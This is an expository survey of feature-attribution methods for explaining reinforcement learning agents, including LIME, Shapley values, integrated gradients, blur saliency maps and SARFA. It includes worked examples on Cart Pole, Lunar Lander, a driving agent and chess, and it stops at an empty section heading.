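# Explaining reinforcement learning agents by ranking state features against a chosen objective

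## Background: agents, state features and attribution scores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that rates the result. It then faces a new situation. Over many rounds, it adjusts how it acts to collect more reward. Agents trained this way have beaten strong human players at Go and chess, but the rule they learn for choosing actions is usually encoded in the weights of a neural network, so people can't read it directly.

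Feature attribution is one way to explain such an agent. It takes a single situation, described by numbers such as a speed, an angle and a distance, and scores each number by its influence on the objective, a quantity chosen by the user. The objective may be the agent's action, its future reward, the risk of a crash or any other measurable quantity. Sorting the scores gives a ranking, for instance that the angle currently matters most and the speed comes second. The methods were developed around control tasks, games and some medical records, where the inputs are named quantities or the pixels of a screen. Attribution over a language model's input text is a separate subject.

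### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities p(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), treats this as a restriction on the state rather than on the process, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

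A policy is the agent's rule for turning a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from now on, G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the next reward. The return usually depends on chance, so we work with its average, called the expected return. The state value v(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards.

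The same chapter has a convenient small example, a robot that collects empty cans. Its battery is either high or low, and that is the whole state. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and on a low battery it can also go and recharge. Each can earns 1. If the battery runs flat the robot loses 3, and people rescue it and recharge it. The chapter leaves the other quantities as symbols, so take some easy numbers. Searching brings in 2 cans on average, waiting half a can, recharging none. A search that starts on a high battery leaves it high or low with equal chance, a search on a low battery runs it flat half the time, and γ is 0.5. If the policy is to search when high and recharge when low, the values must satisfy

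v(high) = 2 + 0.5 × (0.5 × v(high) + 0.5 × v(low))

v(low) = 0 + 0.5 × v(high)

and the solution is v(high) = 3.2 and v(low) = 1.6. The action values on a low battery are then:

- recharge: 0 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6
- wait: 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.3
- search: 0.5 × (2 + 0.5 × 1.6) + 0.5 × (−3 + 0.5 × 3.2) = 0.7

Waiting earns more than recharging in the next step, and recharging is still the better action.

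### States as lists of features

The can-collecting robot has one state feature, its battery charge, but most tasks have more. In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a standard test task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, the four state features are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* has eight: two coordinates, two velocities, the craft's angle, its angular velocity, and one number for each of its two legs, which is 1 if the leg is touching the ground and 0 if not. The agent can fire the main engine, fire either side engine or do nothing. Reward rises as the craft gets closer to the landing pad, slows down and straightens up. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, firing the engines subtracts a little, and the episode ends with 100 points for a safe landing or minus 100 for a crash.

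The reward formula doesn't contain the ranking, because a feature can matter without having its own term. Angular velocity has no term, but a craft that is spinning now will be tilted a moment later, which does affect the reward.

When the state is an image, the features are pixels. One pixel means little by itself, so researchers usually show the scores as a heat map over the image, called a saliency map.

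An attribution method takes an objective f and a state s = (s₁, …, sₙ) and returns a score for each feature, normally with a sign. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has the flu. Sneezing and headache get positive scores, and the absence of fatigue gets a negative score because it is evidence against flu. Sorting by absolute value shows which features matter most in either direction, but the sign is needed to identify those that push the objective up.

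Units can distort a ranking of features. Many scores are slopes, meaning the change in the objective per unit of the feature. For Lunar Lander, Gymnasium lists a conversion factor of 10 for the horizontal coordinate and 6.666 for the height. If the objective has the same slope in both raw numbers, converting them to a common unit of length makes the slope for height one and a half times the slope for the horizontal coordinate. The agent and the state are the same in both cases, so anyone who compares raw slopes should first put the features on a common scale.

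### Local or global, post hoc or readable by design

A local explanation covers one state or its near surroundings, while a global explanation covers the whole policy. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature that matters globally may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa, so neither kind of explanation can replace the other. In Lunar Lander, for example, leg contact does not matter for most of a flight but is decisive at the end. Averaging local scores over many states gives a global score, but positive and negative scores may cancel. If more tilt is dangerous in half the states and harmless or helpful in the others, its average score can be near zero even though tilt matters in almost all of them.

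Explanations also differ in timing. A post hoc explanation is produced after training and leaves the agent unchanged. The alternative is to give the agent a policy that people can read from the start, such as a decision tree, a set of rules or a short equation. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counts 54 works that train a readable policy directly and another 34 that train a readable copy of an opaque one.

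Researchers disagree about whether readable policies perform worse. Davoodi and Komeili (2021), in *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models*, hold that they often do, and that making them complex enough to perform as well makes them hard to read again. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warns against assuming such a trade-off and cites the conjecture that a well-designed readable model generally does as well as an opaque one. Feature attribution is useful either way, because it applies to existing agents and adds information even when a policy is perfectly readable. A decision tree shows how the action depends on the features, but the return and the risk also depend on what the environment does next.

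### LIME, step by step

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the easiest attribution method to follow in detail. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it for classifiers. It only requires running the model, without access to its internals.

1. Perturb the input. Make many altered copies of the case in question. For text, LIME deletes words; for images, it greys out patches; for a state made of numbers, one shifts the numbers.
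2. Query the model. Run it on every copy and record the output.
3. Weight the copies by closeness. A copy z at distance D from the original x gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how wide "local" is.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, so that errors on nearby copies count for more than errors on distant ones. The coefficients are the scores.

LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² plus a penalty for complexity, where f is the black box and π(z) is the closeness weight. In practice, the penalty is a cap on the number of features in the explanation. The lasso selects that many features, and ordinary least squares then sets their coefficients.

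This example uses an invented Cart Pole policy and is small enough to work by hand. The objective is the probability that the policy pushes the cart to the right. We perturb only the pole's angle and angular velocity, measure each in steps of some typical size, and set σ² = 2.

| Change in angle | Change in angular velocity | Probability of pushing right | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
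| +1 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.37 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| +3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| −3 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.01 |

Because the six points lie symmetrically around the original state, each feature's coefficient in the weighted fit is the sum of weight × change × probability divided by the sum of weight × change². This gives 0.401 / 1.671 = 0.24 for the angle and 0.10 for the angular velocity. So the angle ranks first, and a one-step increase in it raises the probability of a push to the right by about 24 percentage points.

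Weighting all six points equally lowers the angle's score to 0.18, because the probability has already reached its maximum and minimum in the last two rows and those points flatten the line. Since the weights affect the score, it also depends on σ, which the user has to choose.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their method. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no linear approximation will fit it, though one can measure the error on the perturbed copies and report it. The choice of features also limits the explanation. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", for example, a list of present and absent patches cannot show that the sepia tone is the reason.

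Still, LIME can reveal problems that accuracy figures don't show. One classifier, trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### How an agent differs from a classifier

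One can run LIME on a policy as above, with the state as the input and an action's probability as the output. The result describes the policy as a function from numbers to numbers. That is enough for some questions but not for others, because an agent does more than label its inputs.

*Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023), a review of 189 studies, begins by contrasting reinforcement learning with supervised learning, which is used to train classifiers. Supervised learning assumes that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and that each comes with immediate feedback. An agent's states are not independent, because each action helps determine the next state. Changing the policy also changes which states the agent typically meets, and therefore what counts as a "normal" value to compare a feature with.

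Feedback is also delayed. In the can-collecting example, the only reason to recharge when the battery is low is so that the robot can collect more cans afterwards. A method that looks only at the policy's current output can show that a low charge makes recharging more likely, but not how the low charge affects the return.

The perturbed copies that LIME uses can be impossible states. Shifting the numbers in a Lunar Lander state one by one soon produces a craft high above the ground with both legs touching it. The network still returns an output for that state, and LIME uses it, even though the state could never occur. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, describe the same problem for supervised models, where treating dependent features as independent produces impossible combinations. With agents, a state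 can also be possible but unreachable from the agent's current state. Davoodi and Komeili make this their main objection to LIME for agents, with a test on a small map where the lava lies behind walls. I think reachability is part of the question rather than a technical nuisance, because a danger that no sequence of actions can bring about is not a risk in the present state.

### Where feature attribution sits among explanations of agents

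Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of steps, or a single action. Among the papers that explain single actions, 54 use feature importance, which identifies the parts of the current state that led to the action, and 31 use expected outcomes, which justify the action by what should follow from it, such as a future state or a particular type of reward. Only four combine the two approaches.

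Of the 54 works on feature importance, 32 draw saliency maps. Another 15 apply general-purpose tools, with 13 using SHAP and three using LIME. SHAP approximates Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could become known. Five works search for a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently.

Explaining a single action can't answer some questions about an agent. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, imagine a music recommender that plays the same song in response to 10% of all requests. Each recommendation is fine on its own, so ranking the features behind one of them would miss the fault, which is the repetition. They pool three earlier surveys and find 105 papers that explain actions, 192 that explain policies, and only three on what they call the objective, meaning the goal the agent itself is pursuing. This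 is narrower than an objective that the user is free to choose.

Attribution to a freely chosen objective is hard to place in any of these schemes. Davoodi and Komeili rank features by their influence on risk, which is not an action, or on any other function of the state. Saulières nevertheless lists their method under explanations of actions, in a catch-all category of two works.

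## What is explained, and what counts as influence

Ranking state features requires choosing an objective and defining "influence". Different ways of altering a feature can give different rankings for the same agent in the same state, as a small driving example shows.

The agent observes its speed, the gap to the car in front and the fuel in its tank. It brakes when the gap is short, slightly more readily at high speed, and never reads the fuel gauge. With invented numbers, the probability that it brakes now is

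b = 0.6 − 0.02 × (gap − 30) + 0.01 × (speed − 20)

with the gap in metres and the speed in metres per second. The user also cares about running dry before the next filling station. Getting there takes between 2.5 and 3.5 litres, every amount in that range being equally likely. Each metre per second above 20 adds 0.02 litres, and braking now adds 0.1 litres because the car has to speed up again. So the probability of running dry is

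d = 3.5 − fuel + 0.02 × (speed − 20) + 0.1 × b

In the current state, the speed is 20, the gap is 30 and the tank holds 3 litres, which gives b = 0.6 and d = 0.56. The formulas hold only near this state, where b and d stay between 0 and 1.

### The objectives

| Objective | In the driving example | Depends on the policy? | Depends on the environment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of an action | The agent brakes now | Yes | No |
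| Estimate of the return | The agent's own forecast of its reward | Only through training | Only through training |
| Return obtained | The reward it will collect on average | Yes | Yes |
| Function of the state, O(s) | Whether the tank holds less than a litre | Usually not | Depends on the definition |
| Expected future sum of a signal | Litres burned from now on | Yes | Yes |
| Probability of an event | The car runs dry before the station | Yes, for a fixed policy | Yes |

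The policy computes the probability of an action from the current inputs alone. If the brakes failed and the inputs didn't show it, the probability of braking would stay the same. The agent's estimate of its return would also stay the same, but the return it actually obtains would fall. The estimate often comes from a separate network. The policy and the environment both shape that network during training, but afterwards it is a fixed function of the state.

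A function O(s) assigns a number to each state, and whoever defines it decides what else that number depends on. Whether the tank holds less than a litre depends only on the state. Davoodi and Komeili, who look for the direction in which risk rises, call a state risky if it is a fatal failure or if no known policy can avoid one from there. This definition depends on the environment but not on the particular agent under study. Their version for hospital patients also uses the recorded frequency with which patients moved from one condition to another, so it partly reflects how doctors treated them.

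The expected future sum is the average of c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … under the policy, where c is any signal the user picks. Researchers call this a general value function. When c is the reward, it is the expected return.

If the objective is the probability of an event, the event must be defined precisely, often with a deadline. *COOL-MC* (2026) describes an agent that orders blood platelets for a regional blood bank. Within 200 steps under its policy, the stock has a 2.9% chance of running out and a 1.05% chance of filling the store. Both probabilities rise if the deadline is later. In a task that never ends, an event that keeps having some chance of happening will eventually happen, so without a deadline the probability may be 1 in every state, and features can't be ranked by their influence on it.

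The highest and lowest probabilities of an event over all policies depend only on the environment. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) computes these limits for a model built from about 17,000 records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In this model, the probability of survival is 0.8751 under the best possible policy and 0.633 under the worst, so the choice of treatment can change it by at most about 0.24. The trained agent reached the maximum. No policy can bring the probability of severe organ dysfunction below 0.4428.

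In that model the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, so the undiscounted return equals the probability of survival. But Gross trained the agent with a discount factor of 0.99, so the discounted return also depends on how long the treatment lasts and differs slightly from the probability of survival as an objective.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues divide what one can explain about an agent into behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Behaviour is how the agent acts, an outcome is a measurable consequence of that behaviour, and a prediction is an estimate of an outcome. They use expected return as the outcome, though the next state or the next reward would also qualify.

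The running example is a car that navigates by road signs, each showing an arrow and a distance. Each turn gives a reward of -1, and reaching the destination gives 10. At the first junction the arrow points right, but the routes to the left and right are equally long. If we hide the sign, a car that follows arrows picks a side at random and still gets a return of 8. The arrow therefore influences the action but not the return. At the second junction a wrong turn takes the car off the map, and hiding the arrow lowers the expected return from 9 to 4.

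The distance on the sign has no effect on a car that only follows arrows, but it helps an observer predict the return. Someone who knows only that the car is at one of the two junctions would estimate a return of 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. If they then read "10 miles" on the sign, they know the car is at the first junction and lower the estimate to 8.

A game of tic-tac-toe shows why explaining an outcome should not be confused with explaining a prediction of it. The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and the expected return is 0 in every state. In one position, the agent has to block the opponent from completing a line. When Beechey and colleagues explain the outcome, the opponent's two squares get the highest scores, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block and lose. When they explain the prediction, all nine squares score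 0, because the result is always the same and no square helps to predict it. Anyone who read the prediction scores as an account of the agent's play would wrongly conclude that no square mattered, even though the agent would lose if it didn't block.

The sign of a feature's score can also change with what is being explained. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct. Seeing this clue helps the agent choose its next guess and raises its expected return, so the clue scores positively for behaviour and for the outcome. It scores negatively for the prediction because a clue of 1 leaves two possible codes, which is a worse position for the agent than a clue of 0, which would have left only one.

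Beechey and colleagues point to several earlier studies that ran SHAP on an agent's value function. The results explain predictions, and it is a mistake to read them as explanations of the agent's behaviour. Suppose the driving agent's reward includes a penalty for running out of fuel. The network that estimates the return will learn to use the fuel gauge, because low fuel predicts the penalty, even if the policy ignores the gauge. An engineer who ranked the features for the value estimate would find fuel near the top and could wrongly conclude that fuel affects how the agent drives.

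### Three senses of influence

The state of the world and the agent's observation of it normally agree, but a test can separate them. Gross's model explicitly separates them by giving each state an identifying number, which an observation function turns into the 47 clinical measurements that the policy receives. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make the same distinction for ordinary models, between a feature's true value and the number that someone plugs into the algorithm.

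Write J(s, o) for the value of the objective when the world is in state s and the agent observes o. Influence can then mean any of these:

- Nudging the input: J(s, o′) − J(s, o), where o′ is the observation with one number shifted. The gauge shows less fuel but the tank is as full as before.
- Hiding the feature: J(s, o) − J(s, o without the feature). The world is the same and the agent has to act without the reading.
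- Changing the feature in the world: J(s′, o′) − J(s, o). There is really less fuel in the tank, and the gauge shows it.

Hiding requires a further assumption about what the agent does when a reading is missing. Here it uses the average of its braking probabilities over typical values, and we suppose that the typical gap is 45 metres and the typical speed 25 metres per second. For the nudges and the changes in the world, take one step to be 5 metres per second more speed, 10 metres less gap or 0.3 litres less fuel. The two formulas then give these influences:

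| Sense of influence | Braking: speed | Braking: gap | Braking: fuel | Running dry: speed | Running dry: gap | Running dry: fuel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nudging the input | +0.05 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.005 | +0.02 | 0 |
| Hiding the feature | −0.05 | +0.30 | 0 | −0.005 | +0.03 | 0 |
| Changing it in the world | +0.05 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.105 | +0.02 | +0.30 |

Fuel has no influence on braking in any of the three senses. Its influence on running out is zero if we nudge or hide the fuel reading, but larger than any other feature's if we change the amount in the tank.

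The first two rows show why. Nudging or hiding a reading can affect the world only through the agent's actions, so every figure for running dry is the figure for braking multiplied by 0.1, the extra risk that comes from braking. The same difference is less stark for speed. A false speed reading raises the risk of running dry by half a percentage point, while actually driving faster raises it by 10.5 points, because a faster car burns more fuel regardless of the speed reading.

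If we change the features in the world, the ranking for braking is gap, speed, fuel. For running dry it is fuel, speed, gap, the exact reverse. If we hide them instead, the order for running dry is the same as for braking, with fuel last. (The minus signs for speed arise because hiding compares the present speed with a higher typical one, whereas the other two rows describe an increase.)

In a similar case, Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, remove an input from a taxi agent's network and recompute the probability of an event, such as running out of fuel. If removing the passenger sensor leaves that probability unchanged, they conclude that the sensor does not influence this aspect of safety. That is correct if influence means the effect of hiding the sensor from the agent. The same test would also show no change for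 the driving agent's fuel gauge, but it would be wrong to infer that the amount of fuel doesn't matter.

Their test also hides the input in every state, whereas Beechey and colleagues hide it only in the state they want to explain. A local ranking needs the narrower test. Otherwise a feature could score highly in the present state because the agent will need it later.

Each sense has its own difficulties. For agents that play from a screen, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that altering pixels leaves the underlying game unchanged and, like LIME's perturbed copies, can produce inputs that would never occur. They instead alter the state of the game, which then draws the new screen. But changing the state can also unintentionally alter other relevant things. They call this a "fat-hand" intervention and give the example of moving the agent to a new position.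 On the road, a higher speed soon shortens the gap, so the user has to decide whether the gap's effect counts towards the score for speed.

The effect of hiding a feature is harder to interpret when features are correlated. Hiding the fuel reading alone changes nothing, because the agent still sees the gap and the speed. Methods that hide several features at once can give a different result. Janzing and colleagues consider a function that returns its first input and ignores its second, where both inputs are 0 or 1 and always equal. Suppose both are 1. With both hidden, the expected output is 0.5. Revealing the second input raises the expected output to 1, since the first must then be 1 too. If the first input is already known, revealing the second adds nothing. The ignored input's score is the average of these two gains, 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25.

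They consider this a flaw and recommend filling in hidden inputs without regard to the known ones, which lowers the score to 0. Beechey and colleagues usually prefer to preserve the correlation, to avoid impossible states. They add that a trained network rarely ignores an input completely, so guaranteeing a zero for unused features is less useful than it seems. The disagreement is about what the score is for. A programmer who wants to know which inputs the policy uses should want fuel to score zero, but someone looking for readings that carry information about the agent's action may not mind if fuel gets credit for its correlation with the gap.

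### Why choose an objective other than reward

The argument for letting the user choose runs as follows.

1. People ask about an agent because they care about some particular quantity, such as the chance of a crash.
2. The reward may leave that quantity out. Gross and Spieker's example is a taxi agent that earns reward for each passenger it delivers and may take no account of collisions.
3. Even a reward that includes it can mix it with other things. The platelet agent's costs combine shortages and expired stock, weighted five to one, so a high cost doesn't show which of them is likely.
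4. Features can rank differently for different objectives, as they do for braking and running dry.
5. So a ranking for the reward may be the wrong ranking for the question.

Failure and risk can also differ. In their Lunar Lander experiment, Davoodi and Komeili counted only crashes as risk. A craft that lands gently in the wrong place has failed its mission but was never in danger. A ranking for mission failure and one for crash risk are both legitimate, and an engineer might need either.

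Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, also object to the usual objective, but they want to replace the action with the reward. They argue that agents learn to collect reward, so a method that accounts only for the action explains the neural network and not the agent. In one of their examples, a car avoids an oncoming vehicle equally well by steering left by 0.12 or 0.15. A method that has to reproduce the exact number may highlight features that don't matter for avoiding the vehicle.

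In another example, two agents move right in response to the same screen, one to catch the middle ball and the other to dodge the left one, and a method based on actions highlights the same features for both. This example is weaker. If the two networks respond alike to all similar screens, identical rankings describe them correctly, and the agents differ in how they were rewarded. If the networks respond differently to some of those screens, altering the input can reveal the difference.

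The main objection to freely chosen objectives is that the result may describe the situation and not the agent:

1. A feature is one of the agent's reasons only if it affects what the agent does.
2. A feature can affect an objective without affecting what the agent does, as fuel does here.
3. So a high rank for the objective doesn't show that the feature is one of the agent's reasons.

This argument is valid and applies directly to Davoodi and Komeili's method. They describe its model of the environment as "environment specific and agent agnostic". A driver who watches the fuel gauge and one who ignores it would get the same ranking in the same state. When Davoodi and Komeili applied the method to intensive-care records, doctors had made the decisions, and no artificial agent was involved.

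Choosing the action as the objective helps, but it doesn't fully reveal an agent's reasons either. Beechey and colleagues warn that their scores show neither causal mechanisms nor internal reasoning. In Minesweeper, they found that some unopened squares hiding mines had negative scores for the return, plausibly because seeing those squares unopened made the agent more likely to open them. The scores for the return couldn't confirm this explanation, so the researchers also computed scores for the probability of opening each square, which supported it.

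The same kind of comparison answers much of the objection. The driving agent's fuel level ranks first for running out of fuel and last for braking, which isn't worrying by itself, since drivers aren't expected to brake because of the fuel gauge. The engineer should also rank the features for pulling in at a filling station. If fuel ranks last there too, the agent is ignoring the feature most likely to leave it stranded.

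## Saliency maps and gradients: influence on an action or a value estimate

A neural network is differentiable, so its derivatives can be used to score its inputs quickly. For an output f(s), such as the probability of an action, the partial derivative ∂f/∂sᵢ is the rate at which f changes when feature i changes and the other features stay fixed. One backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, produces the derivatives for all features at once. These derivatives form the gradient, and an image of them over the agent's screen is called a gradient saliency map or Jacobian saliency map.

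The driving agent's braking probability is a linear formula, so its gradient consists of the formula's coefficients. Multiplying them by the earlier steps gives the same scores as nudging the readings. For a curved function, the two methods can give very different scores, because the gradient measures the effect of an infinitely small nudge.

### Integrated gradients

Suppose a Cart Pole policy pushes the cart to the right with probability

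p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5)))

where x is the pole's lean to the right, scaled so that 0 is upright and 1 is a steep lean. This is the S-shaped logistic function. At x = 1 the probability is 0.993 and the slope, 10 × p × (1 − p), is only 0.07. So the gradient gives the lean a score of 0.07, even though the lean is the only input and the agent would almost never push right if the pole were upright. The curve has levelled off, or saturated.

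Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat this as a basic fault of gradients. Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of the features. It adds up the slopes along the straight line between the two:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over some points on the line. With an upright pole as the baseline and five points, the slopes are:

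| Lean x | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slope of p | 0.18 | 1.05 | 2.50 | 1.05 | 0.18 |

Their average is 0.99, and the distance from the baseline is 1, so the lean scores 0.99. The exact value is p(1) − p(0) = 0.987.

Saturation can reverse a ranking when there is a second feature. Let the probability be 0.9 × p(x) + 0.1 × y, where y is the cart's position on a scale from 0 to 1, and let both features equal 1. The gradient is 0.06 for the lean and 0.10 for the position, so the position ranks first. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) are 0.89 for the lean and 0.10 for the position, so the lean ranks first.

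Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient shows that the agent would act almost exactly as it does now if the pole leaned slightly more. Integrated gradients explain why the agent is pushing right when it wouldn't do so with the pole upright and the cart at 0.

Another way to avoid saturation is to explain the logit, the number the network computes for an action before converting it to a probability. Here the logit is 10(x − 0.5), which has a slope of 10 everywhere. But raising the logit from 5 to 10 adds less than one percentage point to the probability, so a feature can rank high for the logit while barely affecting what the agent does.

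Integrated gradients have two useful properties. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, and two networks that compute the same function always get the same scores. The method needs between 20 and 300 gradient calls per explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that it is the only single-path method that gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer four new sets of conditions, each of which singles out integrated gradients among a class of attribution methods.

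Meeting such conditions doesn't make the method right for every purpose. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole change in f to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from baseline to input, while Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

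The conditions also don't specify the baseline, which can matter more than the choice of method. In the logistic example, changing the baseline lean from 0 to 0.5 lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.49, and changing it to 0.9 lowers the score to 0.01. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero, such as a black image. Named features often have no such neutral value. For example, a gap of 0 metres to the car in front means a collision, not the absence of a car. An alternative is to use a typical state. For the driving agent, a baseline with the typical gap and speed gives the same scores as hiding the readings, because the formula is linear.

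Like LIME's perturbed copies, points on the straight line can be impossible states. For example, the midpoint between a Lunar Lander state in the air and one on the ground has both leg sensors at 0.5, although each sensor can only read 0 or 1.

### Blurring part of the screen

Gradients were the main saliency tool for game-playing agents until Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) proposed blurring instead in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They found gradient maps hard to interpret and argued that moving an image along its gradient usually makes it stop looking like a real screen. Blurring a small patch removes information more naturally. For example, blurring the patch that contains the ball in Pong gives the policy less precise information about the ball's position.

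The method works as follows.

1. Make a blurred copy A of the current frame I.
2. Choose a pixel (i, j) and build a mask M that is close to 1 there and fades smoothly to 0 further away.
3. Mix the two images: I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M, pixel by pixel.
4. Run the network on I′ and score the pixel by ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖², where π is the list of logits for all actions.
5. Repeat for every fifth pixel in each direction and fill in the rest by interpolation.

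The agents in this study had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the return V. For the critic, the score is ½(V(I) − V(I′))². The actor's and critic's saliency maps can look very different. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an alien while the agent was preparing to shoot it, and the critic's highlighted the alien once a shot was on its way.

Greydanus and colleagues mainly used the maps to form ideas about agents' strategies. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. Just before this shot, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that exploited a predictable opponent. This is plausible, but they based it on the map rather than on a match against a different opponent.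 In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps showed that the agent wasn't tracking the ghosts, so they checked the reward and found that it was zero when a ghost caught the agent. They also tested the method on agents with hints planted on the screen, where they knew which pixels should matter.

The score can rank a feature highly even if the feature doesn't affect the action. Suppose the logits for left, right and stay are 2, 1 and 0. If blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 0, the ball scores ½ × 1² = 0.5. If blurring the points display changes them to 3, 2 and 1, the display scores ½ × (1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5. The display ranks above the ball, even though adding the same amount to every logit leaves the action probabilities unchanged.

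### SARFA: specific and relevant features

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to avoid this kind of error. SARFA alters one feature at a time, for example by removing a piece from a chessboard, and compares the agent's action values Q before and after. It then combines two terms.

- Specificity. Convert the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax, P(s,a) = e^Q(s,a) / Σ e^Q(s,a′), and let Δp be the fall in the probability of the chosen action. If removing a piece lowers all Q-values equally, Δp is 0.
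- Relevance. Leave out the chosen action, apply the softmax to the others, and measure how much their relative probabilities change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Then K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 if nothing changes among the other actions and approaches 0 as the change grows.

The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either term is low.

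In Puri and colleagues' example, White moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes all of White's moves worse. White's knight is essential because it protects another bishop. Removing one black pawn would make a different move more attractive. The Q-values below are invented to match these roles, with A as the chosen move. The table also gives the blur method's score, computed from Q-values instead of logits, and the drop in A's Q-value, which Iyer and colleagues use in an earlier method.

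| Piece removed | Q of A, B, C | Half the squared change | Drop in Q of A | Δp | K | SARFA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2, 1, 0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Queen | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | 2, 1, 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

SARFA ranks the knight first and scores the queen 0, while the squared change ranks the pawn first. But SARFA still scores the pawn 0.48, whereas the simple drop in Q scores it 0. The relevance term lowers the pawn's score by only about a fifth, from the 0.59 it would have with K = 1. When Δp is small compared with K, the score is roughly 2Δp, whatever the value of K. In tasks with only two actions, such as Cart Pole, the relevance term has no effect because the single remaining action always has a relative probability of 1.

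Most of the evidence for SARFA comes from chess. Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 club-strength players, with or without a saliency map for the correct move.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Blur method's score | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Drop in Q | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The players did worse with either of the older maps than with no map. In another test, three expert players marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores separated marked from unmarked pieces with an area under the curve of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That figure stayed the same when the researchers removed a random unimportant piece from each position.

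These results show that SARFA picks out the pieces that good players consider important, but not that its scores match how the program chose its move. A useful hint would help the players even if the scores didn't match. The program was Stockfish, a chess engine that finds moves by searching ahead and that the researchers did not train by reinforcement learning. For Go, they showed a position played by the reinforcement learning agent MiniGo, and for Atari, some frames from Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders. SARFA's maps were more focused in these examples, but the researchers did not measure the difference.

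Puri and colleagues list further limits. Removing pieces can't show how important an empty square is, and it can create illegal positions. Testing features one at a time misses those that matter only in combination.

### Aiming the methods at cost or risk

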